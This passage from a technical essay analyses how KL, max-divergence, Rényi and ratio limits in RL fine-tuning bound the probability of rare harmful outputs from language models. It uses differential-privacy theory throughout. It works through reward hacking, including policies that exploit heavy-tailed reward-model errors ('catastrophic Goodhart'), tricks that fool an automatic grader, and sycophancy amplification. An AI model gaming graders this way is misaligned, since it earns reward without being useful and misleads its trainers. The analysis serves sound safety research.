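The cap applies to good outputs as much as to bad ones. Suppose a reference model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time. A policy limited to one nat of max-divergence from the reference can solve it at most 2.7% of the time. Reaching 90% requires at least ln 90 ≈ 4.5 nats, and that limit also allows a one-in-a-million harmful event to rise to 90 in a million. If the reference succeeds only once in ten thousand attempts, reaching 90% requires at least 9.1 nats, and the probability of the harmful event could rise to 0.9%.

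The KL divergence required is not much smaller than the max-divergence. Raising a probability from 1% to 90% takes at least 3.8 nats of KL, and a limit that high would also allow the harmful event's probability to reach 32%.

When the reference already produces good outputs fairly often, the cap can lower the achievable average score only modestly. The best policy under a max-divergence budget of ε keeps only the highest-scoring fraction e^(−ε) of the reference's outputs. If the scores are normally distributed, one nat of max-divergence raises the average by 1.02 standard deviations, compared with 1.41 for one nat of KL. A max-divergence budget of about 1.6 nats matches the KL gain, while still limiting a one-in-a-million event to about 5 in a million.

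A harder problem is that a cap on max-divergence can rule out a policy because of outputs that almost never occur. Suppose a controller draws steering commands from a normal distribution, and training shifts the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, but the likelihood ratio grows without limit in one tail, so the max-divergence is infinite. Mironov notes that, for the same reason, adding normally distributed noise to a statistic can't achieve pure differential privacy for any ε.

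Vyas and colleagues accept that max-divergence "might be too stringent in some applications", because it excludes models that are arguably still safe. Besides KL, they suggest requiring only that the policy be close in content to some other distribution that satisfies the cap. Closeness could be measured by something like the number of edits between texts. For long outputs, they suggest comparing passages instead of whole documents. It might then be acceptable for ten generated pages to share a hundred words with a protected work if those words were spread out.

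## Budgets over long outputs and repeated use

A language model produces its output one token at a time, so a developer can limit the divergence at each token, over the whole output, or over everything a user receives across many requests. A per-token limit that looks strict can still allow a large total divergence over a thousand tokens.

### From tokens to whole outputs

P(y) and Q(y) are both products of token probabilities, so the log ratio of an output is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Averaging this sum over outputs drawn from P gives the chain rule for KL:

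KL(P||Q) = average under P of Σ (KL at step t)

The KL at step t compares the two policies' next-token distributions after the tokens so far. For max-divergence, the largest possible sum can't exceed the sum of the largest terms:

D∞(P||Q) ≤ Σ (largest max-divergence at step t)

Suppose a KL budget of one nat applies to a whole output of 1,000 tokens. A policy can match the reference on 999 of them and use the entire budget on the one that begins a command to delete a user's files. If the reference gives that token a probability of one in a million, the policy can raise it to 9.5%. The decoding method of He and colleagues is designed to carry unused KL allowance forward from token to token. Because the total KL is an average over outputs, a policy can also exceed one nat by a wide margin on a few outputs if it stays close to the reference on the rest.

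A budget of 0.001 nats per token adds up to the same total but prevents the policy from using it all on one token. The deletion token's probability can then reach only about 0.023% at any one step. But suppose the command could begin at any of the 1,000 tokens, and the reference gives it one chance in a million each time, whatever came before. The reference then has a 0.1% chance of producing the command somewhere in the output. A policy that raises the probability to 0.023% at every step has about a 20% chance, close to the 22% that a whole-output budget of one nat would allow.

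With a limit of 0.001 nats of max-divergence per token, the chance of a deletion command stays almost exactly at 0.1%, because no step can raise it by more than a factor of about 1.001. Over 1,000 tokens the limits add up to one nat, which allows an increase by a factor of e, but only for events that depend on every token, such as reproducing a particular 1,000-token passage.

Budgets that grow with length can still be useful against copying. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter language models on separate parts of a dataset and combined them token by token. Their bound on the combined model's max-divergence from the safe model averaged about 0.16 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens that is roughly 158 nats, which is too large to limit the probability of a one-in-a-million event. But the token distributions had an average entropy of about 2.24 nats, so a typical 1,000-token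 passage has a probability of around e^(−2,235) under the safe model, and the budget keeps its probability under the combined model below about e^(−2,077). Vyas and colleagues call this kind of calculation crude because it assumes that every passage behaves like the average.

### A thousand small steps

Suppose each of 1,000 steps has a two-sided ratio limit of 0.01 nats, so that no token's probability can rise or fall by more than about 1% of its value. The worst-case total is 10 nats. That limit alone would allow a one-in-a-million event to become 22,000 times more likely, raising its probability to 2.2%.

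*Concentrated Differential Privacy* proves that a two-sided limit of ε implies a KL divergence of at most ε²/2. That is 0.00005 nats for each step here, so the KL total is at most about 0.05 nats.

The square comes from cancellation. Suppose the model has only two tokens, A and B. The reference picks A with probability 49.75% and B with probability 50.25%, and the steered policy reverses these figures. The log ratio is 0.01 for A and −0.01 for B, so the KL divergence is

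0.5025 × 0.01 − 0.4975 × 0.01 = 0.00005

Each policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers another's. These gains and losses mostly cancel in the average, leaving only a small difference.

An output reaches the worst-case total of 10 nats only if it consists of A repeated a thousand times, which the steered policy produces with a probability of about 10⁻²⁹⁹. The log ratio of the policy's 1,000-token outputs averages 0.05 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and exceeds one nat on only about one output in 800. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives a similar example with random noise added to k published statistics. The likelihood ratio reaches its maximum only if all k noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k). The simple sum is still the tightest possible bound if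 the guarantee has to cover every possible output.

For a one-in-a-million event, the worst case is the set of outputs with the most A's. The steered policy raises its probability to about 4.6 in a million, and no other policy with the same step limits can raise it further. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) calculates exactly how far such steps can add up, and a repeated choice between two outcomes reaches that limit. The result holds even if an adversary chooses each step after seeing the earlier results. The worst-case total of 10 nats therefore overstates the possible increase by a factor of nearly 5,000.

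This saving over many steps depends on the lower limit on the ratio; the one-sided cap that was enough for a single output does not provide it. For example, suppose a filter removes about 1% of the next-token probability at every step and scales up the rest. Every surviving token then has a log ratio of 0.01, and no sampled token has a negative log ratio to offset the gains. After 1,000 steps, every output the policy can produce has a log ratio of 10 nats, so the KL divergence is also 10 nats. An event made up entirely of surviving outputs becomes the full 22,000 times more likely.

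### Caps with an exception probability

Privacy researchers use the gap between typical and worst-case totals by allowing a small exception. The relaxed cap is

P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ

for every event E, where δ is the exception probability. When it holds for every pair of neighboring datasets, the guarantee is called approximate differential privacy.

The bound P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ holds if the log ratio exceeds ε with probability at most δ under P. The outputs in E whose log ratio is at most ε have total probability at most e^ε Q(E) under P, and the rest have total probability at most δ. This δ is larger than necessary because the argument ignores the probability that the second group has under Q. Steinke gives the exact δ, which is the average under P of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)), where Z is the log ratio. In the two-token example with ε = 1, the simple argument gives a δ of 0.12%, while the exact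 value is about 0.011%.

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the advanced composition theorem in 2010. If each of k steps has a two-sided limit of ε, then for any δ above zero the relaxed cap holds for the whole sequence with

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

*Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) also gives the version for steps that have their own exception probabilities. In that version, k steps, each with exception probability δ₀, together add kδ₀ to the total.

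For 1,000 steps of 0.01 nats and δ = 10⁻⁹, the first term is 2.04 and the second is 0.10, so the total is about 2.1 nats instead of 10. The probability of a one-in-a-million event can then rise to at most about 8.5 in a million.

The first term accounts for random variation in the log ratio, which grows with the square root of the number of steps. The second accounts for its average, which grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually becomes larger. In the two-token example, the average reaches the standard deviation after 40,000 steps, when both are 2 nats. After a million steps the average is 50 nats, more than the 13.8 needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

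Extra information about the steps can tighten the overall bound. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes an earlier result by Ghazi and colleagues, who also limit each step's total variation distance. This would help with a policy that changes some tokens' probabilities by the full 1% but leaves most of the probability unchanged.

The exception probability δ has to be well below the chance of harm that a developer will tolerate. A policy that produces E with probability δ and otherwise follows the reference satisfies the relaxed cap with ε = 0, even if E is impossible under the reference. If the tolerated chance is one in 100,000, a δ of 10⁻⁵ equals that entire chance, while a δ of 10⁻⁹ is a ten-thousandth of it. Steinke suggests values of δ up to about 10⁻⁶ for privacy, but if a harm has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, a δ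 of 10⁻⁶ would by itself let that probability double.

Mironov gives similar advice for datasets, where δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still expose a fraction δ of the records every time. He also points out that the same ε and δ can describe a guarantee that weakens gradually, with larger ratios becoming less and less likely, or one that fails completely with probability δ.

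When the step limits are two-sided, a smaller δ raises the total only slightly, because δ enters the theorem through the square root of a logarithm. In the example, reducing δ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵ raises the total from 2.1 to 2.7 nats.

### Turning a KL budget into a relaxed cap

The guarantee that Vyas and colleagues prove for KL budgets, mentioned earlier, is a relaxed cap of this kind. Their Lemma 2.3 applies when the log ratio of an output drawn from P is, except with probability δ, within a fraction η of its average. If the KL divergence is at most K, then

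P(E) ≤ e^((1+η)K) Q(E) + δ

The proof splits E as before. Outputs in the normal range have log ratios of at most (1 + η)K, and the others have a total probability of at most δ.

The fraction η can be large when K is small. In the two-token example, the KL divergence is 0.05 nats but the standard deviation is 0.32. With δ = 10⁻⁹, η has to be nearly 40, so the exponent is about 2 nats, which is close to the figure from advanced composition and about 40 times the KL divergence. Longer outputs with the same step limits have a smaller η, because the average grows faster than the standard deviation.

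In practice, it is hard to show that the log ratio is concentrated. A few thousand sampled outputs can give a good estimate of the KL divergence, but checking an exception probability of 10⁻⁹ takes billions. If training has taught a policy to produce a harmful output once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of a few thousand will probably miss it. A measured KL divergence does not guarantee concentration, but two-sided limits on every step do, without needing such a test.

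### Rényi bounds

Rényi divergences lead to a bound with no exception probability. For an order α above 1,

D_α(P||Q) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α)

The power α gives extra weight to outputs with high likelihood ratios, and a higher order gives them more. Suppose D_α(P||Q) is at most D. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence is still at most D if an observer records only whether E occurred, so

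p^α q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D)

Dropping the second term, which is never negative, and solving for p gives

p ≤ (e^D q)^((α−1)/α)

This bound appeared earlier without proof. Mironov derives it from Hölder's inequality, a standard inequality for sums of products. The table compares the bound's ceilings at orders 2 and 10 with those for KL and max-divergence.

| Order α, budget of one nat | q = one in a million | q = one in a billion | Reduction in the ceiling |
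|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 9.5% | 5.9% | 1.6-fold |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.0052% | 32-fold |
| 10 | 9.8 in a million | 20 in a billion | 500-fold |
| ∞ (max-divergence) | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a billion | 1,000-fold |

The last column shows how much the upper bound on the event's probability under the policy falls when a developer makes the event a thousand times rarer under the reference. The drop is far larger for Rényi divergence than for KL, even at order 2, which is one reason to consider a Rényi penalty in training.

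The dropped term matters mainly at low orders and for small budgets. Keeping it lowers the order-2 ceiling from 1.6 to 1.3 in a thousand but hardly changes the order-10 ceiling. Mironov notes that the bound doesn't approach q as the divergence goes to zero, even though P and Q are identical at zero divergence.

Rényi budgets of the same order also add up over steps. A developer can keep running totals for several orders and use whichever gives the lowest bound at the end. Budgets with an exception probability δ are harder to combine. Mironov and *Concentrated Differential Privacy* both mention Jack Murtagh and Salil Vadhan's result that finding the best possible ε and δ for steps with different limits is #P-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist.

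In the example with 1,000 steps, *Concentrated Differential Privacy* gives a Rényi divergence of at most 0.05α in total. The lowest bound for a one-in-a-million event comes from an order of about 17, and it is 5.0 in a million, close to the exact ceiling of 4.6. Mironov's own formula for this situation is

p ≤ q × exp(2ε√(k ln(1/q)))

It gives 10.5 in a million because it uses a looser bound on the divergence of each step. But it depends directly on the event's reference probability, so it doesn't require choosing δ or α.

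### Small changes in a model

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, apply the same bound to errors in probability models. For example, an engineer with an approximate model Q of a queue might want to know how far its estimate of the probability of an overflow could be from the probability under the true model P. Dupuis and colleagues choose the Rényi order that gives the lowest bound. This bound is never higher than the multiplicative cap, which is the bound at order ∞. However, if KL(P||Q) is log(1/q) or more, no order gives a limit below 100%.

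Rényi divergence gives a useful limit for the controller from the discussion of max-divergence, whose normally distributed steering commands shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. The max-divergence was infinite, and the KL divergence of 0.005 nats alone allows a one-in-a-million event to reach 870 in a million. The Rényi divergence of order α is 0.005α nats, and the best order, about 53, limits the event to 1.7 in a million. The true maximum is 1.6 in a million.

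Dupuis and colleagues then consider how quickly a rare event's probability changes, relative to its size, when a parameter changes very slightly. Estimating this rate directly requires simulating the rare event, and each kind of event needs its own simulation method. Their bound requires only log(1/q) and the distribution of the score, which is the rate at which each outcome's log probability changes with the parameter. The bound is therefore the same for all equally rare events.

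The usual alternative bound uses the Fisher information, which is the variance of the score. It grows in proportion to 1/√q, so it is almost useless for rare events. For example, if only one draw in a million from a normal distribution exceeds some value, moving the mean up by a hundredth of a standard deviation makes such draws about 5% more likely. The bound from Dupuis and colleagues is about 5.3%, while the Fisher information bound is 1,000%. (A small algebraic slip in their worked example would make the first figure 5.4%.) A variance, like KL, is an average, so it gives little information about the rare outcomes where the score is largest.

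### Repeated queries

Budgets add across a user's many prompts as they add across the tokens of one response. If each response has a max-divergence budget of ε, n responses have a budget of nε. This is true even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier responses. Kairouz and colleagues analyze the analogous situation for database queries.

The combined budget matters when harm comes from putting several answers together. Steinke describes an employer who regularly sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. One count reveals almost nothing about any individual, but an increase on the day someone joins the company may reveal that she is pregnant. The user in Aloni Cohen's example relied on the same weakness to recover a secret one bit at a time. The cap held for every response, but the total grew with the number of prompts.

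If a single response is enough to do harm, a much tighter bound than the combined one is available. The chance that at least one of n responses falls in E is at most n times the cap for one response, or n e^ε q. With a budget of one nat per response, a one-in-a-million event has at most a 0.27% chance of occurring in 1,000 responses, while the combined budget of 1,000 nats would give no protection. With a relaxed cap, the exception probability δ also counts once per response, so a δ of 10⁻⁹ could add up to 0.1% over a million responses.

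Enough attempts make a rare event likely even under the reference policy. If an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt under the reference, someone who can recognize success and keep trying has an even chance of succeeding within about 693,000 attempts. If the policy can differ from the reference by one nat of max-divergence, that number could fall to about 255,000, and with one nat of KL divergence it could fall to seven. A service that sends ten million responses a day would produce an average of about ten such outputs a day under the reference, up to 27 under the max-divergence budget, and up to about 950,000 under the KL budget.

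Tightening the divergence budget can't bring the number of these outputs below ten. The developer has to make the event rarer under the reference, block it separately, or limit the number of attempts. With a max-divergence budget of one nat, the developer can allow at most about 3,700 responses to keep the chance of even one such output below 1%.

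## What KL-regularized training does to a rare event in theory

The ceilings so far apply to every policy within a budget, whatever the reward. Training produces one policy, and the reward largely determines how likely a rare event is under it. The policy that perfect training with a KL penalty would produce has an exact formula.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let r(y) be the reward for output y. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

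J(P) = (average of r(y) under P) − β KL(P||Q)

The best policy is

P*(y) = Q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Here β is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL, and e^(r(y)/β) is the output's weight. If one output earns β more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e. Outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference. Z is the average weight under the reference, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

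To prove this, take logarithms of the formula to get r(y) = β log[P*(y)/Q(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective gives

J(P) = β log Z − β KL(P||P*)

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is zero only when P = P*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives essentially this proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

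Summing P*(y) over an event gives

p = q × (average weight of outputs in E) / Z

where the average uses the reference's proportions. Training raises E only if its outputs have a higher average weight than outputs in general.

### How the event switches on as β falls

Suppose the reward is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. Then Z = 1 − q + q e^(1/β), and the penalty's only effect is to multiply the odds of E by e^(1/β). For a one-in-a-million event:

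| β | Factor on the odds | p | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 148 in a million | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.0724 | about 1 million | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The probability p of E reaches 50% at about β = 1/log(1/q), or 0.072. Making E certain requires a KL divergence of log(1/q) = 13.8 nats, which adds a penalty of 13.8β and raises expected reward by almost 1. The penalty exceeds the gain when β is above 0.072. As β halves from 0.109 to 0.054, p rises abruptly from 1% to 99%.

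A given β therefore has very different effects on common and rare events. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% success takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A β of 0.23 multiplies the odds by 81. If a prompt's rewarded outputs have a reference probability of one in a million, the same β raises that probability to 81 in a million.

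Other rewarded outputs can also limit how much training raises the probability of a rare event. Suppose E is a trick that fools an automatic grader, and the reference gives honest correct answers 10% of the time. If both earn a reward of 1, Z is at least 0.1 × e^(1/β), so the trick can become at most ten times as likely as under the reference, and its probability stays below ten in a million however small β is. As β approaches zero, P* approaches the reference conditional on earning the reward, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. But if the trick earns 1.5, it becomes more likely than the honest answers once β falls below about 0.043.

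Some developers train for at least one success in k attempts instead of success on a single attempt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy has the same form, with β replaced by

β_eff = β / [k(1 − p)^(k−1)]

While p is small, β_eff is about β/k, so the sharp rise in a rare event's probability starts sooner. As p grows, β_eff rises and slows the increase. With k = 8, a success that starts at one in a million reaches about 23% at β = 0.1, compared with 2.2% for ordinary training. At β = 0.05, it reaches only about 30%, compared with 99.8% for ordinary training.

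### The cap that a bounded reward implies

Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest possible rewards. Then Z is at least e^(r_min/β), and no output's weight exceeds e^(r_max/β), so

D∞(P*||Q) ≤ (r_max − r_min)/β

The best policy under a KL penalty can raise an event's probability by at most a fixed factor over the reference policy, although a KL limit alone implies no such cap. By the same argument, the ratio of the event's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy is at least e^(−(r_max − r_min)/β).

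The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, is a differential privacy tool of the same form. It gives each possible result a score calculated from the dataset and chooses result y with probability proportional to e^(ε × score/(2Δ)), where Δ is the most that one person's record can change any score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues point out in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) that P* is this mechanism multiplied by a reference policy. If one record can change any reward by at most Δ, a single output drawn from P* satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter 2Δ/β. The factor of 2 arises because the record can raise one output's reward by Δ while lowering all the others by Δ.

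The cap relative to the reference is a special case of this result, because the reference Q is the best policy for a constant reward. If that constant is the midpoint of the reward range, no reward differs from it by more than half the range, and doubling that gives the bound above.

The cap is often too large to be useful. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.05, it allows the probability to rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. This doesn't restrict a one-in-a-million event at all, though it would limit the probability of a one-in-a-trillion event to 0.05%. With the same reward range, β must be at least 0.22 to guarantee no more than a hundredfold increase.

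When rewards accumulate over several steps, the range in the formula is the range of the total reward. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, considers rewards between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. If each action has only one possible result, as when a language model adds a token to a text, the cap for a whole sequence is e^(H/β).

An agent in a random environment can exceed that cap. In one of Liu's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between quitting with nothing and continuing. Continuing leads to a large payoff half the time and to another such choice the other half. The best policy continues more often than the reference at every stage, so the likelihood ratio of a run that keeps missing the payoff rises at each stage even though the run earns nothing. In tasks with no fixed length, the ratio can grow without limit.

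A weaker bound survives. If H is now the expected number of steps, Liu's result gives

p ≤ (e^(2.75H/β) q)^(1/(1 + 6H/β))

The proof bounds a Rényi divergence of order slightly above 1, and the result resembles the Rényi bounds described earlier. With β = H, it caps the probability of a one-in-a-million event at about 21%, compared with 2.7 in a million for predictable environments. The constants are probably loose, but Liu shows that some power of this kind is unavoidable when β is at least H.

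### Unbounded rewards and imperfect training

If rewards have no upper limit, the cap is infinite. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that learned reward models normally have no upper limit, because their last layer can output any number. Suppose rewards under the reference are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. Then P* shifts the reward distribution up by 1. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats, but the max-divergence is infinite, as it was for the shifted steering commands. If the upper tail of the rewards falls only exponentially, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no best policy exists. With heavy-tailed rewards, this happens at every β.

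Rescaling the reward also changes the cap. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of answers and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of 16 succeeds, the reward gap between success and failure grows from 1 to about 4, so β has about a quarter of its nominal strength in that update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that the success probability under GRPO converges to a value that is higher than the reference policy's and depends on both β and the initial success probability.

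A more basic problem is that the cap applies to P*, not to the policy P that training actually produces. If P falls short of the maximum of J by s, the earlier identity gives KL(P||P*) = s/β, which again limits only an average. With β = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.01, P is 0.1 nats from P*, so an event that P* produces once in a million outputs could have a probability of 1.2% under P. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a policy is very close to P* in total variation distance but has infinite KL from the reference, because it sometimes produces an output to which the reference assigns zero probability.

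Trained policies can fall far short of the highest average reward possible at a given KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimated this limit at each level of KL for two tasks, summarizing posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and responding safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Policies trained with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, remained well below the limit even after an extensive search for good settings.

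One possible cause is that a model can't represent P*. In a small example by Dymetman, a three-token sequence earns the reward if its first and last tokens match. The model's choice of third token depended only on the second, so it couldn't take the first into account. The reference earned the reward about 35% of the time, so P* could make no sequence more than about 2.9 times as likely as it was under the reference. At β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% of its probability on a single sequence that the reference produced less than 18% of the time, an increase of more than fivefold.

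### Penalty and constraint

The best policy under a KL constraint has the same exponential form. The developer chooses K instead of β, and β takes whatever value makes the KL divergence equal K. With a reward of 1 on a one-in-a-million event and K = 1, β is about 0.0865 and p is 9.5%, as before.

A KL constraint and a fixed KL penalty can produce different policies when the training setup changes. For example, if the developer doubles every reward, the constrained policy stays the same, because β doubles with the rewards. If β is fixed at 0.0865, p rises from 9.5% to 99.99% and the KL rises to 13.8 nats.

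If E instead becomes a thousand times rarer under the reference, training with the penalty still multiplies its odds by the same factor, so p falls from 9.5% to about 0.01%. Under the constraint, the best policy still uses the whole budget, so β drops to about 0.056 and p falls only to 5.9%. Making the reference safer therefore helps much more under a fixed penalty, provided that β is above the switch for that event. A constraint protects better when the size of the reward is uncertain, although the ceiling it puts on p is high.

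### The best policy under a ratio cap

Now suppose the constraint is P(y) ≤ e^ε Q(y) for every output. The best policy gives each output e^ε times its reference probability, starting with the highest reward and working down, until the next output would push the total above 1. That output gets whatever probability remains, and the rest get zero. No other policy can do better, because moving probability from a lower-reward output to a higher-reward one that is still below its limit would raise the average reward.

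This is the earlier policy that keeps only the top fraction e^(−ε) of the reference's outputs, as quantilizers do. Its average reward is the reference's average reward over that fraction. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) uses the same equivalence for costs, where the average cost under the worst distribution allowed by a ratio cap equals the average over the costliest fraction of outcomes.

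Under the max-divergence constraint, only an output's rank matters, not the size of its reward. Even if a faulty grader gives an output a reward of a million, the output's probability rises by at most a factor of e^ε. The cap holds for unbounded rewards and for any policy that satisfies the constraint, however badly training optimized the reward.

*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves the case with both an upper and a lower limit on the ratio of new to old probability. The best policy multiplies the probability of high-reward outputs by the upper limit and that of the rest by the lower limit. If the limits are 1 + c and 1 − c, the dividing line is the median reward. If they are e and 1/e, the policy raises the probability of the top 27% of outputs and reduces that of the rest to 37% of its former value. For normally distributed rewards, this increases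 the average reward by 0.78 standard deviations, compared with 1.02 when only the upper limit applies.

Ao and colleagues also show that PPO approximately optimizes toward this solution. Its objective pushes each ratio only as far as a limit, but doesn't force the ratio to stay there. PPO measures ratios against the policy before the latest update, not the original reference, so even if each update raised probabilities by a factor of at most 1.2, 76 updates could make a one-in-a-million event certain.

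### Reward per unit of KL

Much recent theory concerns how much average reward a policy can gain for a given KL divergence. Mroueh's 2024 paper proves that the gain is at most √(2σ² KL) when rewards under the reference have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². This limit holds for any training algorithm. If the tails are somewhat heavier, the bound has an additional term proportional to KL. For rewards between 0 and 1, we can set σ = 1/2, which gives Pinsker's bound of √(KL/2).

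Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the upper bound with an exact value for the best policy:

gain = β [KL(P*||Q) + KL(Q||P*)]

Averaging r(y) = β log[P*(y)/Q(y)] + β log Z under P* and under Q, then subtracting, gives the gain in expected reward. This gain also equals a covariance under the reference policy Q, so a developer can estimate it before training by sampling outputs from Q and scoring them. In the paper's experiments, about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β required more samples.

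Such an estimate can miss a rare event. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt to calculate their limits. If the only rewarded outputs have a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples will include none of them 99% of the time. The estimated gain is then zero at every β, while the true gain at β = 0.05 is almost 1.

A policy's average reward and KL also don't determine how likely it makes a rare event. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the theoretical limit at every level of KL. By Mroueh's bound, its KL is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 nats for N = 100. A policy with that KL could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event E to 31%. But best-of-100 can produce E only if at least one of its hundred draws is in E, so E's probability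 is at most 100 in a million.

The reference's average reward can be a poor guide to how much training raises the probability of a rare event. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, the best policy at β = 1 raises the probability of the top millionth of outputs by reward to 87 in a million. Now suppose a grading error gives a different one-in-a-million set of outputs a reward 15 standard deviations above the mean. The reference's average reward changes by only 0.000015 standard deviations, but the best policy produces those outputs about 66% of the time.

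*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar reversal between two groups of answers. Every answer in the first group earns a reward of 1, while most answers in the second group earn 0 but a small fraction earn more than 1. If one in a thousand answers in the second group earns 2 and the rest earn 0, the first group's average reward is 500 times higher. Training raises the first group's probability relative to the second's when β is above about 0.145, and lowers it when β is below that.

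Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors average out to zero, the loss in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share, and such an error may also be hard to see in a test of overall accuracy. For example, giving a reward of 1 instead of 0 to a one-in-a-million event adds only 0.001 to the root-mean-square error under the reference policy.

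## Training experiments with KL, Rényi and ratio limits

A reward model's errors are most harmful when a few of them are very large. Suppose the model overrates every output by at least one point, and under the reference policy the error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³. The average error is only 1.5 points, but one output in a million has an error above 100.

Consider a policy that produces outputs with errors above t on a fraction 10/t of occasions and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Those outputs have an average error of 1.5t, so the policy gains about 15 points of average reward whatever t is. Its divergence from the reference depends heavily on t:

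| Threshold t | Probability under Q | Probability under P | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | Max-divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | 20.7 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 25.3 |

By exploiting larger errors less often, the policy keeps its reward while its KL divergence falls toward zero. Its max-divergence keeps growing.

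This works because the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. If that probability fell as e^(−t), the same policy would have a KL divergence of 9.7 nats at t = 100 and 9.9 nats at t = 1,000, so using larger errors would not reduce the divergence.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, a policy can raise the average reward by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily small. Let q_t be the reference's probability of a reward above t, and suppose a policy raises it to c/t. For large t, this raises the average reward by at least about c, because it moves a fraction c/t of the probability to rewards above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q_t).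 Because the reward is heavy-tailed, log(1/q_t) is smaller than a·t for any positive a once t is large enough, so the KL divergence is smaller than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows, for any gain c.

The proof also applies to language models. The policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on whether the reward exceeds t, so the KL divergence over whole outputs equals the KL divergence over rewards.

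A policy can gain proxy reward, the reward used in training, without becoming more useful. Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into true usefulness and an error. If usefulness is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference in KL has nearly the same average usefulness as the reference. In the last row of the table, the policy matches the reference on 99.99% of outputs while its proxy reward rises by 15 points. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

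They don't claim that training will find these particular policies. With a KL penalty, they think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence will both keep growing. With a KL cap, they expect usefulness to suffer because the policy must trade off the quality of its ordinary answers against how often it exploits the grader and how large an error it exploits. Once the errors are huge, giving worse ordinary answers would lose far less reward than exploiting the errors less often.

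A KL penalty works if the errors are independent of usefulness and have thin enough tails. The best policy weights each output by e^(r/β), which is the product of a factor for usefulness and a factor for error. Lowering β therefore raises average usefulness, without limit if usefulness has no maximum. This can fail without independence. In one of the paper's examples, usefulness is normally distributed, but the grader makes errors only on outputs whose usefulness is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher reward then favors those outputs, and average usefulness never rises above about 1.

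### The tails of real reward models

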